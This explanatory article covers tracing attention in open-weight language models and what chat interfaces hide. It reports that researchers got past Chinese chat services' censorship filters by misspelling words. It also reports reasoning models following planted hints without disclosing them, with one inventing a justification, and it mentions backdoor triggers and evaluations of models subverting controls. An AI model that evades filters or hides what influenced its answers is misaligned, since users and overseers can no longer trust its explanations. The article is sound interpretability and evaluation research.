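# Tracing attention in open-weight language models to study behaviour that chat interfaces hide

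## How a language model uses attention, and what open weights are

A language model is a neural network that takes text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. Almost every large one relies on attention, an operation that brings information from earlier points in the text to the point where the model is working. Each time, the model computes attention weights, numbers between 0 and 1 that determine the proportions in which it mixes that information. An attention trace records all the attention weights from one run. Chat products such as ChatGPT do not give users this record, but people who download a model's parameters can make one themselves. Some researchers do so to study hidden behaviour, meaning things that a model does, or is disposed to do, that ordinary conversation with it does not show.

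The word "weight" has two meanings here. A model's weights are its parameters, the billions of numbers (trillions in the largest models) that training adjusts and that then stay fixed. Attention weights are numbers the model computes afresh for each text as it runs, so they are not in the downloaded file.

### From text to a prediction

Most language models today are transformers. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced the design for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Their model used one stack of layers to read the source sentence and another to write the translation. Many later language models use a single stack, which reads a text and continues it.

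Before the text reaches the model, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A space in front of a word can change how it is cut. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes small models in which "Ralph" with a space in front of it was a single token, while "Ralph" without the space became two, "R" and "alph". The model then replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers set during training. That list had 512 entries in the original transformer and can have tens of thousands in a large model.

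At each position, the model starts with the token's original vector, and each layer in turn adds something to it. Elhage and colleagues call this running total the residual stream. A layer affects later layers only through this total. What it adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it by adding the negative.

A standard layer has two parts, attention followed by a feed-forward layer. Attention moves information between positions. The feed-forward layer processes each position separately, so at the tenth token it has no access to the ninth token's vector. It multiplies the vector at its position by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function (the original transformer set negative numbers to zero), multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream.

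Without attention, a transformer could predict the next token only from the current one. That is enough to guess "Obama" after "Barack", but not for most predictions. In a standard transformer, information from earlier in the text can reach the current position only through attention. This is a large part of why records of attention look promising to people who want to know how a model arrived at its output.

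After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix and gets a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It converts the scores into probabilities. The software that runs the model picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

### One attention head, worked by hand

An attention layer consists of several attention heads that run side by side. Each head copies information from earlier positions to the current one, and all of them follow the same formula, which Vaswani and colleagues call scaled dot-product attention:

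softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

At every position, an attention head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices to get three short vectors, called the query, the key and the value. The query describes the kind of information that would be relevant at the current position. The key describes the kind of information available at a position, and the value is the content the head passes on from that position. Q, K and V are tables that hold these vectors, one row per position, and d is the length of a query or key.

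Suppose an invented attention head processes the text "Anna thanked her brother", where each word is one token. Its queries and keys have four entries. At the third position, "her", the query is (1, 1, 1, 1). The keys are (1, 1, 1, 1) at "Anna", (1, 1, 0, 0) at "thanked", and (1, −1, 0, 0) at "her", which is included because a position can also attend to itself.

To compare a query with a key, the head takes their dot product by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. This gives 4 for "Anna", 2 for "thanked" and 0 for "her". The head divides these by √4, or 2, to get scores of 2, 1 and 0. The softmax function then turns the scores into shares. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and divides each result by their sum, 11.11. The resulting attention weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights always add up to 1, so giving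 more to one position leaves less for the others.

Now the head mixes the value vectors in these proportions. The values below have two entries each, to keep the sums short.

| Position | Score | Attention weight | Value vector | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2 | 0.67 | (1, 0) | (0.67, 0) |
| thanked | 1 | 0.24 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.24) |
| her | 0 | 0.09 | (1, 1) | (0.09, 0.09) |
| Sum | | 1.00 | | (0.76, 0.33) |

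The result, (0.76, 0.33), lies closest to the value at "Anna". One last matrix, the output matrix, expands the result to the full length of the residual stream, and the head adds it to the stream at "her". From then on, the vector at "her" carries information from "Anna".

Dividing by √d changes the weights a good deal. Without it, the scores would be 4, 2 and 0, and the weights about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Dot products also tend to get larger as d, the length of the vectors, increases. If the entries of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so at a length of 64 a typical dot product is around 8 in size. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such large scores make the softmax's gradients, which training uses to adjust the parameters, extremely small. Dividing by √64, which is 8, brings the typical score back to about 1.

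The fourth word, "brother", has played no part so far because the causal mask stops each position from attending to later ones. A language model learns by predicting each token from the ones before it, and if a head at "her" could read "brother", the model would have access to the token it is supposed to predict. Before the softmax, the model sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, which makes its weight 0 because e to the power of minus infinity is 0. If the key at "brother" would otherwise have given a score of 3, "brother" would take about 64% of the attention at "her" without the mask. The mask reduces this to 0, so the other three weights are those in the table.

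A single head can produce only one such mixture at each position, and averaging blurs the information it combines. Vaswani and colleagues therefore gave each attention layer eight heads with separate matrices, so that the model could draw on different kinds of information from different places at once. Each head worked with vectors of 64 entries instead of 512, which kept the total computation close to that of one full-sized head. Models now have many more heads. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) lists 40 layers of 32 heads for Mistral-Small-24B (1,280 heads in total), 80 layers of 64 for Llama-3.1-70B (5,120) and 88 layers of 96 for Mistral-Large (8,448). Each head has its own set of attention weights at every token.

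Some recent models have attention weights in only a fraction of their layers. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 93 layers, and its model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 24 of them as full-attention layers. The other 69 use linear attention, which keeps a fixed-size running summary of the earlier text. Linear-attention layers "produce no distribution over positions" (*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, 2026), so they have no attention weights to record. K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, uses sparse attention in the 24 layers that previously had full attention, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. In sparse attention, each position reads from a selected subset of the earlier positions.

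Going by the configurations in *ArchSpace* (2026), two other model families have a similar proportion of full-attention layers. Qwen3.5 has one after every three linear-attention layers, and OLMo3 has one after every three sliding-window layers. The heads in sliding-window layers do compute ordinary attention weights, but in OLMo3 only over a window of 4,096 tokens.

### Where a head looks and what it copies

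In the worked example, the weights 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 were settled before the value vectors came into play. Different values would have changed what arrived at "her" and left the weights as they were. Elhage and colleagues built their analysis of transformers on this separation. Write xⱼ for the residual stream at position j, and Aᵢⱼ for the attention weight that position i gives to position j. With Wᵥ for the matrix that makes the values and Wₒ for the output matrix, what the head adds at position i is

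hᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ Wₒ Wᵥ xⱼ

A head uses its query and key matrices to compute the attention weights A. Together these matrices form the query-key circuit, which determines where the head attends. The product Wₒ Wᵥ is the output-value circuit, which determines what the head copies from an attended position and how that affects the position that receives it. Wₒ Wᵥ acts on each position's vector separately, and A only mixes vectors across positions.

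Elhage and colleagues use a thought experiment to justify treating the two circuits separately. They imagine running a model once and saving every attention pattern, then running it again with those patterns fixed, so that the query-key circuits are no longer used. In the simplified models they studied, which had attention but no feed-forward layers, the rest of the computation is a linear function of the input tokens, so most of the complexity is in choosing where to attend.

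Their one-layer models also made a kind of mistake that illustrates the separation. Suppose one head helps to complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". It attends back to "keep" from both "in" and "at", which helps the model predict "mind" after "in" and "bay" after "at". But the output-value circuit receives only the vector for "keep", with no information about which of the two words the head is attending from. It therefore raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay" in both places, which makes the model more likely to write "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such bugs. Somebody who looked only at the attention weights would see a strong, sensible link from "in" to "keep" and no sign of the error.

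The query-key circuit is easier for people to read than the output-value circuit. Oskin (2026), in *Legible-by-Construction*, calls the first a readable "where" and the second an opaque "what". An attention pattern is a table of shares that anyone can plot, while a value vector is a list of numbers, and none of them has to correspond to anything a person could name. In Oskin's example, a conventional 12-layer model continued "It was the best of times, it was the" with "worst". When Oskin translated the contributions of individual components into vocabulary tokens, those of two feed-forward units made sense. One promoted superlatives and the other promoted negative words like "hell" and "dead". The attention heads promoted incoherent tokens, with "worst" below rank 44,000. This is a single sentence in a small model, and the translation method may suit feed-forward units better, as Oskin also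 argues. Still, it shows that a readable attention pattern doesn't guarantee readable content. An attention trace holds the weights A, so it records what the query-key circuits produced and leaves out the output-value circuits.

### Open weights, chat interfaces and interpretability

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, outsiders can download, run and alter. People often call such models "open source". Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, consider that name wrong for most of them, because the developers withhold the datasets and the training pipeline. The weights are enough for tracing attention, since anyone who has them and sufficient hardware can run the model on any text and save its intermediate computations. A company can release a closed model's weights later, but it cannot recall them once other people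 have copied them.

In the first months of 2026, open-weight models were on average about four months behind the best closed models on the capability index of the research group Epoch AI.

Most people use language models through a chat interface, the finished product in which users exchange messages with a model, including any filters and instructions around it. ChatGPT is a chat interface, and the GPT models are components of it. Open-weight models can also sit behind chat interfaces, so a researcher with a downloaded copy may have full access to the same model that website users can only exchange messages with. Software developers can often use an application programming interface (API), through which their programs send requests to a hosted model and receive its output. Tse and colleagues note that an API alone does not give the access to parameters that some interpretability research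 requires.

That research belongs largely to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the computations inside a neural network. Elhage and colleagues compare it to reverse engineering a compiled program, a file of machine instructions, into source code that a person can read. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers in this field want to know how a model solves a general class of problems, rather than why it made one particular decision. By their standard, someone who understands a mechanism should be able to use that knowledge to predict what the network will do, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling the network more closely.

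Sharkey and colleagues divide the work into three steps, in which researchers break the network into parts, form hypotheses about what each part does, and test them. Attention heads are an obvious choice of part, but an imperfect one, because a single head can serve several unrelated functions. Researchers can observe a model by saving values such as attention weights while it runs undisturbed, which shows what accompanied a given output. A trace of where the heads attend can suggest a hypothesis, but testing it usually requires intervening as well. This means changing one of the model's internal values during the run, for instance by removing a head's contribution, and checking whether the output changes.

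## What a chat interface hides and what open weights add

Chat users lack the access needed to record or change a model's internal values. They also cannot tell where a refusal came from. The model may have written it, a filter may have blocked the question before it reached the model, or the product may have replaced the model's full answer with an error message. These cases can look identical on the screen, so a researcher who wants to trace a refusal inside the model first has to find out whether the model wrote it.

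### Four ways a behaviour can stay hidden

In the simplest case, the chat product has separate filtering software that deletes the model's answer, replaces it with a stock message, or blocks the question so that the model never answers it. Anyone who runs the model without that software can see what the model would have written. A programming interface is sometimes enough for this, but the provider may run filters there too.

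A provider may also withhold the reasoning trace, the text a reasoning model writes before its answer, or show users only a summary. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read the full trace, including anything the model left out of its answer. But the model generates the trace too, and it can leave things out just as an answer can.

Sometimes the model itself has learned in training not to disclose something. Downloading such a model and chatting with it changes little, because the tendency to refuse or mislead is in the weights. Researchers can instead write the first words of the answer and let the model continue, or compare the probabilities of possible answers. They can also look for the withheld information in the model's activations (the intermediate values it computes, such as the residual stream), or retrain the model to be more forthcoming. Researchers have tested how well such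 methods work on censored Qwen models and on AuditBench, a set of models with deliberately planted hidden behaviours.

The hardest case is behaviour that appears only on rare inputs. A model with a backdoor, for example, seems normal unless its input contains a particular trigger. If the trigger is three tokens long and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵ possible sequences, and no level of access directly reveals the right one. Someone with the weights can at least narrow the search by computing gradients, which indicate how to change an input to make a given output more likely.

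### Levels of access

| Level of access | What a researcher can do | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Chat application | Exchange messages, with the product's filters and instructions in place | What ordinary users get |
| Programming interface | Write the instructions, change settings, send thousands of queries | Behaviour that depends on the product's instructions, or that turns up in a small share of answers |
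| Raw text completion and token probabilities | Supply any text, including the start of an answer, and read the probability of each next token | Answers that the model could give but seldom does |
| Full reasoning trace | Read everything the model writes before its answer | Influences that the answer omits |
| Activations and attention | Record internal values, including every attention weight | Information that the model computes but does not write |
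| Right to alter the weights | Retrain the model or remove parts of it | Answers that training suppressed, and the parts that produce a behaviour |

Open weights provide every level except the first, because the chat application is separate software that the developer keeps. The order is rough, since some programming interfaces return a full reasoning trace but no token probabilities.

A chat model receives a conversation as one long text, with special markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. The application normally inserts these markers. In raw text completion, the researcher writes the whole text, and can leave the markers out or begin the model's turn with a phrase such as "The protesters wanted". The model continues from there, which skips the point at which a trained refusal usually starts.

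Token probabilities help with behaviour that is uncommon but not tied to a rare input. Suppose a model answers a question with "Yes" once in 1,000 times and with "No" otherwise. The chance of seeing at least one "Yes" in n attempts is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, so it takes about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing one. A researcher who can read the token probabilities can see the 0.001 probability of "Yes" in a single run. This is simple only when the behaviour depends on one token. For a longer answer, the researcher has to multiply the probabilities of all its tokens, and there may be many ways to word it.

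### What five Chinese chat services block

Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues presented *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, a study of filtering in Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen, at the NDSS security symposium in February 2026. With three experts on information controls in China, they compiled 80 potentially sensitive questions and put each into English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. Between March 9 and 16, 2025, a program typed all 240 versions into each website, character by character, collecting five samples of each. The researchers decrypted the traffic between their own browser and the companies' servers to compare what a server sent with what the page displayed.

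The input filters of DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen blocked some questions before they could be answered, and blocked the same ones every time. All four services blocked both Chinese versions of a question about what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989.

The services could also search the web before answering. Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek and Kimi sometimes sent the search results to the browser and then blocked the exchange. In one test the researchers asked Kimi about "knat nam" and told it to reverse the letters of each word. Kimi searched for "Tank Man", the man who stood in front of a column of tanks near Tiananmen Square, and then blocked the reply.

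An output filter checks the answer while the model is still writing it. When the researchers asked Qwen who leads China, the server sent a complete reply naming Xi Jinping, but the page showed only a content warning. Output filters were far less consistent than input filters. Of 349 cases in which a service blocked a question at the output stage, only 29 recurred in all five samples. This would be expected if the filter reacts to the wording of the answer, which varies from run to run.

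| Service | Question versions blocked at least once, out of 240 | Most common stage |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 | Output (79% of its blocks) |
| Kimi | 117 | Output (53%) |
| DeepSeek | 88 | Output (62%) |
| Qwen | 62 | Input (74%) |
| Doubao | 14 | Input (89%) |

Ablove and colleagues did not need the weights to discover this filtering. When DeepSeek or Qwen blocked an answer at the output stage, the browser had on average already received most of it. They also got past every input and output filter, mainly by misspelling sensitive words in the question and asking the model to use substitutes in its reply. They note that the open-source equivalents of the hosted models lack these filters, so a downloaded copy shows what the model does without them. But even a complete attention trace from that copy would contain no sign of the blocking.

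Some refusals came from the models themselves. DeepSeek gave the same stock refusal 36 times, including to a question about the Great Leap Forward. Across the services, questions that drew this kind of refusal did so in about three of five samples on average. In one sample, Qwen described the dismissal of the foreign minister Qin Gang as a normal rotation of officials, and in the other four it cited reports of an extramarital affair. Ablove and colleagues call these observations anecdotal because their subject was the filters. The difference between a filter's block and a model's refusal matters for anyone who plans to look inside the model, but the screen does not always show which occurred. DeepSeek's input blocks carried no warning, so the researchers had to inspect the traffic to distinguish them from the model's own refusals.

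The figures describe one week in March 2025, and all five companies were changing their services that year.

### What reasoning models leave out of their answers

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared the reasoning traces of 12 reasoning models with the answers that followed them. Young gave the models 498 multiple-choice questions from two standard tests, MMLU and GPQA, with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. The six types of hint included one that attributed the wrong answer to a professor and one that said it came from unauthorized access to the answer key. Young kept the 10,506 responses in which the model chose the hinted wrong answer and searched the reasoning trace and the visible answer separately for words connected with the hint.

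In 55.4% of these responses, only the reasoning trace mentioned the hint. Both the trace and the answer mentioned it in 32.4%, and neither did in 11.8%. Only the answer mentioned it in 48 responses (0.5%). The share of trace-only mentions varied widely between models, at 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B and 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. None of the 819 answers from GPT-OSS-120B contained a hint word, although 93% of its traces did.

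The 55.4% figure does not measure deliberate concealment. Young read more than 60 responses closely and found that, in the models with the highest rates, the most common visible answer was a bare letter. In an anatomy question, Step-3.5-Flash worked out that A was correct, noted that the answer key gave C, decided to follow the key, and answered "C". The prompt had asked for exactly one answer, so a single letter is a reasonable reply. The experiment also had no follow-up question, and a user who asked the model why it chose C might have learned about the hint.

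Other answers were misleading, not just short. On a question about diabetes and urinary catheters, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning supported option B, but the model chose the hinted option, D, and defended it with an explanation about diluted urine that was not in the trace. GPT-OSS-120B wrote in one trace that it would "not explicitly state 'D is false'" in its final reasoning, to avoid confusion. Someone who saw only the answers would have had no reason to suspect either one.

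Keyword matching is a crude measure. It misses hints that the model paraphrases, in the trace or in the answer, and it can count words that have nothing to do with the hint. Young's lists include "source", "sequence" and "evaluation", which could easily turn up in a discussion of biology or law. A trace of several thousand tokens has many more chances to produce these false matches than a one-letter answer, so they would make the gap between trace and answer look larger than it is. Cases in which the model ran out of tokens before finishing its answer would also inflate the gap, but Young estimates that they add at most about three percentage points.

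A trace can also mention a hint without admitting that the hint influenced the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), a companion paper on the same data, used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint or only mentioned it. By this stricter standard, 69.7% of the traces acknowledged the hint's influence, compared with about 87.5% by keywords. The share of traces that fail to disclose what influenced the model may therefore be closer to 30% than to 12%.

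In those cases, seeing more of the text does not help, and Young suggests looking at activations instead. The study itself did not examine them. Young reached all 12 models through a hosted programming interface that returned reasoning traces, without needing to download any of them. The paper calls all 12 open-weight but lists the size of ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash as undisclosed. This seems inconsistent, since anyone can download an open-weight model and measure its size.

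### What else a downloaded copy allows

Providers can update a hosted model, often without outsiders being able to tell, while a downloaded file of weights stays the same until somebody changes it. An earlier study found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged influential hints in 39% of cases, but the figure was 74.8% as scored by the judge in Young's companion paper. Young's more explicit hints and the judge's broader definition of acknowledgement could explain the difference, but Young also lists the possibility that the provider updated the model between the two studies. Two groups that run the same downloaded file can rule out such an update.

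Open weights also make it easier to repeat a run exactly. A model's scores for the next token depend only on its weights and the input, and the randomness comes from how the software picks a token. If the software always picks the highest-scoring token, the same file and input should produce the same text. Small rounding differences between chips or software versions can still change which token scores highest when the scores are close, and once one token differs, the rest of the text may differ too. Researchers with their own copy can keep the hardware and software the same. Young, who used a hosted interface, could only set the randomness to zero and fix the seed (the number that starts the random generator), and not every provider supports seeds.

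Interventions, such as removing an attention head's contribution, depend even more on having the weights, because users can't make them through a chat application or an ordinary API. For researchers who want to test a hypothesis drawn from an attention trace, the ability to intervene is probably the most important benefit of open weights.

Other people can then check the result by downloading the same weights, repeating the intervention and trying it on inputs that the original researchers did not choose. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, thinks evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access when outsiders evaluate closed models.

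Weights alone do not show where a behaviour came from, so researchers also want the training data. In September 2026, Ai2, the institute that develops the Olmo models, described how the interpretability company Goodfire had used Ai2's open training data and methods to trace unwanted behaviour back to individual training examples and test targeted fixes. Most developers of open-weight models do not release enough for anyone to repeat this work on their models.

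### The case against relying on open weights

The most capable models are closed. Transformer, a weekly AI newsletter, reports in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* that DeepSeek itself put V4 three to six months behind the leading models when it released V4 in April 2026. Epoch AI puts the average lag at about four months. A lag of a few months might not matter for studying a basic mechanism, such as how a head copies a name. It matters more for a behaviour that appears only once models become capable enough, because outsiders cannot study it in open weights until open models catch up. Companies also use unreleased models internally.

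A downloaded model lacks parts of the product that affect what users see. In the five Chinese services, much of what users encounter comes from filters that are not included with the weights. The weights also do not include the instructions that a company places before each conversation. If these instructions tell the model to avoid a topic, a downloaded copy without them may discuss it freely, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the website does too. To study the product, a researcher also has to test the website or reconstruct its instructions, though the reconstruction may be wrong.

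Model size also limits this work. The largest DeepSeek model in Young's study has 685 billion parameters, which take up 685 gigabytes at one byte each, not counting activations. Many researchers can only afford to examine the internals of smaller models, which may behave differently. Young found trace-only mentions in 58.9% of responses from OLMo-3-7B-Think and 88.3% from OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, but cautions that this is a single comparison, and the two models also belong to different versions.

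There is also no simple rule for converting results from one model size to another. In the companion paper, the number of parameters a model uses per token explained only about 7% of the variation in how often its reasoning acknowledged hints. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think are the same size, but their rates were 56.3% and 81.0%. A finding from a small open model is therefore a reason to test a larger one, but poor evidence of how the larger one behaves.

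*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, argues that some of the most serious risks arise while a company is still using a model internally, often long before release. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems scheme against their developers, adds that other risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. This limits what anyone can learn from a finished model, even with open weights, because the early internal use has already happened and the weights don't show how the company monitors the model or what procedures it follows.

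### Outside evaluators inside the companies

As a middle option between a chat interface and open weights, some developers let outsiders examine closed models in 2026 on terms the developers set. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot early that year with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access to its most capable internal models and their raw reasoning traces.

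Anthropic went further on October 15, when it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". It explained that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. The team's six members have company hardware and a place to work. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, they can use internal tools and systems almost as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team does. They can see a model's activations only as far as the risk team's tools allow.

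OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September to match Anthropic's commitment. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). The assessors may get model checkpoints (copies saved at different stages of training), source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs.

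Only Goodfire is explicitly assigned to analyse model internals. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. METR is assigned to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and its access includes sampling text from checkpoints. To record attention weights, METR would also have to run the checkpoints with software that saves their internal values.

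Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. The team will also examine whether the reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable. OpenAI has promised the team selected models and checkpoints, including unreleased ones, and the tools and computing power for independent tests.

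Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has a narrower agreement. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work starting in early December, with access to raw reasoning traces from a handful of models, at least one of them internal. Transluce can use some of its own tools and ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce points out that this is not comparable to employee-like access. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but likewise says that, as a whole, it falls short of what Altman pledged.

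This access can expose withheld reasoning traces, and it covers unreleased models that open-weight research cannot reach. It does much less to help others check the findings. Transluce is not allowed to publish results about internal-only models, and OpenAI can request redactions in Transluce's report. Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can require redactions. It soon did so for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

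## How a full attention trace is recorded

A full attention trace contains one number for every combination of layer, head, reading position and read position. The 0.67 in the worked example was the number for one head in one layer, with "her" as the reading position and "Anna" as the read position. For a text of N tokens, each head's numbers form an N × N matrix. Each row adds up to 1, and the causal mask makes every entry above the diagonal 0.

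### Capturing the weights

To make a trace, a researcher downloads the model's weights, loads them into a software library and converts the prompt into tokens. For a chat model, the prompt should include the turn markers, since heads attend to those too. Some libraries can then return the attention weights. In Hugging Face's Transformers, the researcher sets `output_attentions=True` to get them.

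The alternative is to attach hooks, functions that the software calls at chosen points in the model's computation. *The Hook System*, from the documentation of the interpretability library TransformerLens, explains that a hook can copy or change the values at its point. One command runs the prompt and returns the next-token scores along with the saved values, either all of them or only those whose names match a filter. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists one hook in each layer for the attention scores before the softmax and another for the weights after it. The researcher saves the list of tokens with the weights because the rows and columns are otherwise unlabelled.

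When the model writes an answer, each new token adds one row of attention weights per head. The researcher can save these rows as they appear, or wait for the answer to finish and run the whole text through the model once. Later tokens cannot affect earlier rows, so both methods give the same attention weights apart from small rounding differences.

### Why fast attention code never stores the matrix

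The basic implementation of attention, called "eager" in Hugging Face's *Attention backends*, builds the full attention matrix in memory. Software that serves many users normally uses fused code instead, which runs all the steps of attention as one program on the graphics chip. The best-known version, from *FlashAttention* (2022), splits the matrix into blocks that fit in the chip's small, fast memory and processes them in turn.

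The head from the worked example shows why this leaves no weights to save. Its scores were 2, 1 and 0, and e to the power of these is 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Suppose the code processes "Anna" and "thanked" as one block. It adds 7.39 and 2.72 to get a running sum of 10.11. It also multiplies each number by its value vector, which gives a running total of (7.39, 2.72). The next block contains only "her" and brings the sum to 11.11 and the total to (8.39, 3.72). Dividing the total by the sum gives (0.76, 0.33), as before. The code never computed 0.67, 0.24 or 0.09. It would have needed the final sum for that, and by then it had already discarded the scores. (Real code also rescales the partial results so that the numbers do not get too large.)

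Fused attention code produces exact output, and its memory use grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of the square of that length, as *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) explains. In training, this reduces memory use by a factor of 10 to 20, according to *FlashAttention-2* (2023). A researcher who requests attention weights from fused code may get an empty entry for every layer.

The simplest solution is to switch to the eager implementation, which takes one setting in Hugging Face's library. This was too slow for *Your Model Already Knows* (2026), a study of models that control robots. The study kept the fused code, saved the inputs to the layers, and recomputed the attention weights afterwards for the one layer it needed.

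*OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) changed the fused code so that it exports every weight above a chosen threshold. On Llama-3.1-8B, with prompts of about 16,000 tokens, this reduced the number of tokens processed per second by 5.2%, compared with 19.9% for recomputing the weights. Since each row adds up to 1, a threshold of 0.01 leaves at most 100 entries per row. But a head that spreads its attention evenly over 8,000 tokens gives each a weight of 0.000125, so none of those weights would be exported.

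Hooks also slow generation. Blum and colleagues found that changing one layer's activations through TransformerLens increased the average time per generated token by 443%. The slowdown hardly matters for a few prompts, but it would matter for a service with many users.

### How much storage a trace needs

The number of entries in a full attention trace is the number of layers, times the number of heads per layer, times the square of the number of tokens. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads. At 8,192 tokens, its trace has 32 × 32 × 8,192², or about 69 billion, entries, which take 137 GB at two bytes each. The model takes about 16 GB at the same precision.

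| Tokens | Entries | Size at two bytes each | Size without masked entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 268 million | 0.5 GB | 0.3 GB |
| 8,192 | 69 billion | 137 GB | 69 GB |
| 131,072 | 17.6 trillion | 35 TB | 18 TB |

The software can move each layer's matrices to disk before it starts on the next layer, so the full trace does not have to fit on the graphics chip at once. At 8,192 tokens, one layer's matrices take up about 4.3 GB. Researchers can also save only part of the trace. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026), which traced how models use images while reasoning, prioritised layers 11 to 20 because these contributed most to the result. This is reasonable when earlier tests have shown which layers matter, but researchers studying hidden behaviour often will not know that in advance.

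Saving the residual stream at the start of every layer and recomputing attention weights when needed takes much less storage than saving the full trace. In Llama-3.1-8B, the stream has 4,096 entries per position, so saving it for 8,192 tokens takes about 2.1 GB, one sixty-fourth of the full trace.

### What current models allow researchers to record

These calculations assume full attention in every layer, which is now rare among the best open-weight models. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 that were high-performing as of September 22, 2026, and only K2-Horizon-375B had full attention in every layer. In the paper's wider list of releases, none of the six from 2022 and 2023 combined different kinds of attention, but 17 of the 27 from 2026 did.

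| Design | Examples among the 11 models | What a trace can contain |
|---|---|---|
| Keys and values shared between heads | K2-Horizon-375B (all layers), Qwen3.8-27B (one layer in four) | All weights |
| Sliding window | MiMo-V2.6-Pro (60 of 70 layers) | Weights inside the window |
| Sparse selection | GLM-5.3 (all layers), MiniMax-M3 (57 of 60) | Weights on the selected positions |
| Keys and values compressed for each token | Kimi K3 (one layer in four), GLM-5.3 | All weights that the layer computes |
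| Several tokens compressed into one entry | DeepSeek-V4 Pro | Weights on groups of tokens |
| Linear attention | Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B (three layers in four), GLM-5.3-Flash (34 of 45) | No softmax weights |

Sharing keys and values between heads saves memory without removing anything from the trace. Each head still has its own queries, so two heads with the same keys can attend to different positions. K2-Horizon is also useful for studying how attention develops during training. *K2-Horizon* (Xing, 2026) reports that the model's developers released checkpoints from every stage, so a researcher can trace the same prompt at each checkpoint and compare the results.

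In a sliding-window layer, information from outside the window can still reach a position indirectly, as *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) describes. With a 4,096-token window, position 5,200 cannot attend to position 1,000. But if position 3,000 attends to position 1,000 in one layer, position 5,200 can get that information from position 3,000 in a later layer. Someone tracing this information has to follow both steps.

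Sparse attention gives no weight to positions outside a selected subset, so a recorded zero may mean that a position was excluded or that it received very little attention. To tell which, a researcher has to save the selection as well. Some layers in GLM-5.3 reuse a selection made in an earlier layer, so the reason a position is missing may be found in that earlier layer. In late October, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 as the most capable models with released weights. Neither uses ordinary full attention in every layer.

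Compression affects a trace most when it merges tokens. Kimi K3 compresses each token's keys and values separately, so each of its full-attention weights still refers to a single token. DeepSeek-V4 Pro also stores entries that each summarise several tokens. If a head gives one of these entries a weight of 0.3, the trace does not show which token in the group was important.

For linear-attention layers, researchers can sometimes calculate a substitute for the missing weights. Tan and colleagues show this for Mamba-2, a related design that also keeps a fixed-size memory. The output at position t includes the input from each earlier position i, multiplied by the coefficient

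Mₜᵢ = (cₜ · bᵢ) × aᵢ₊₁ × … × aₜ

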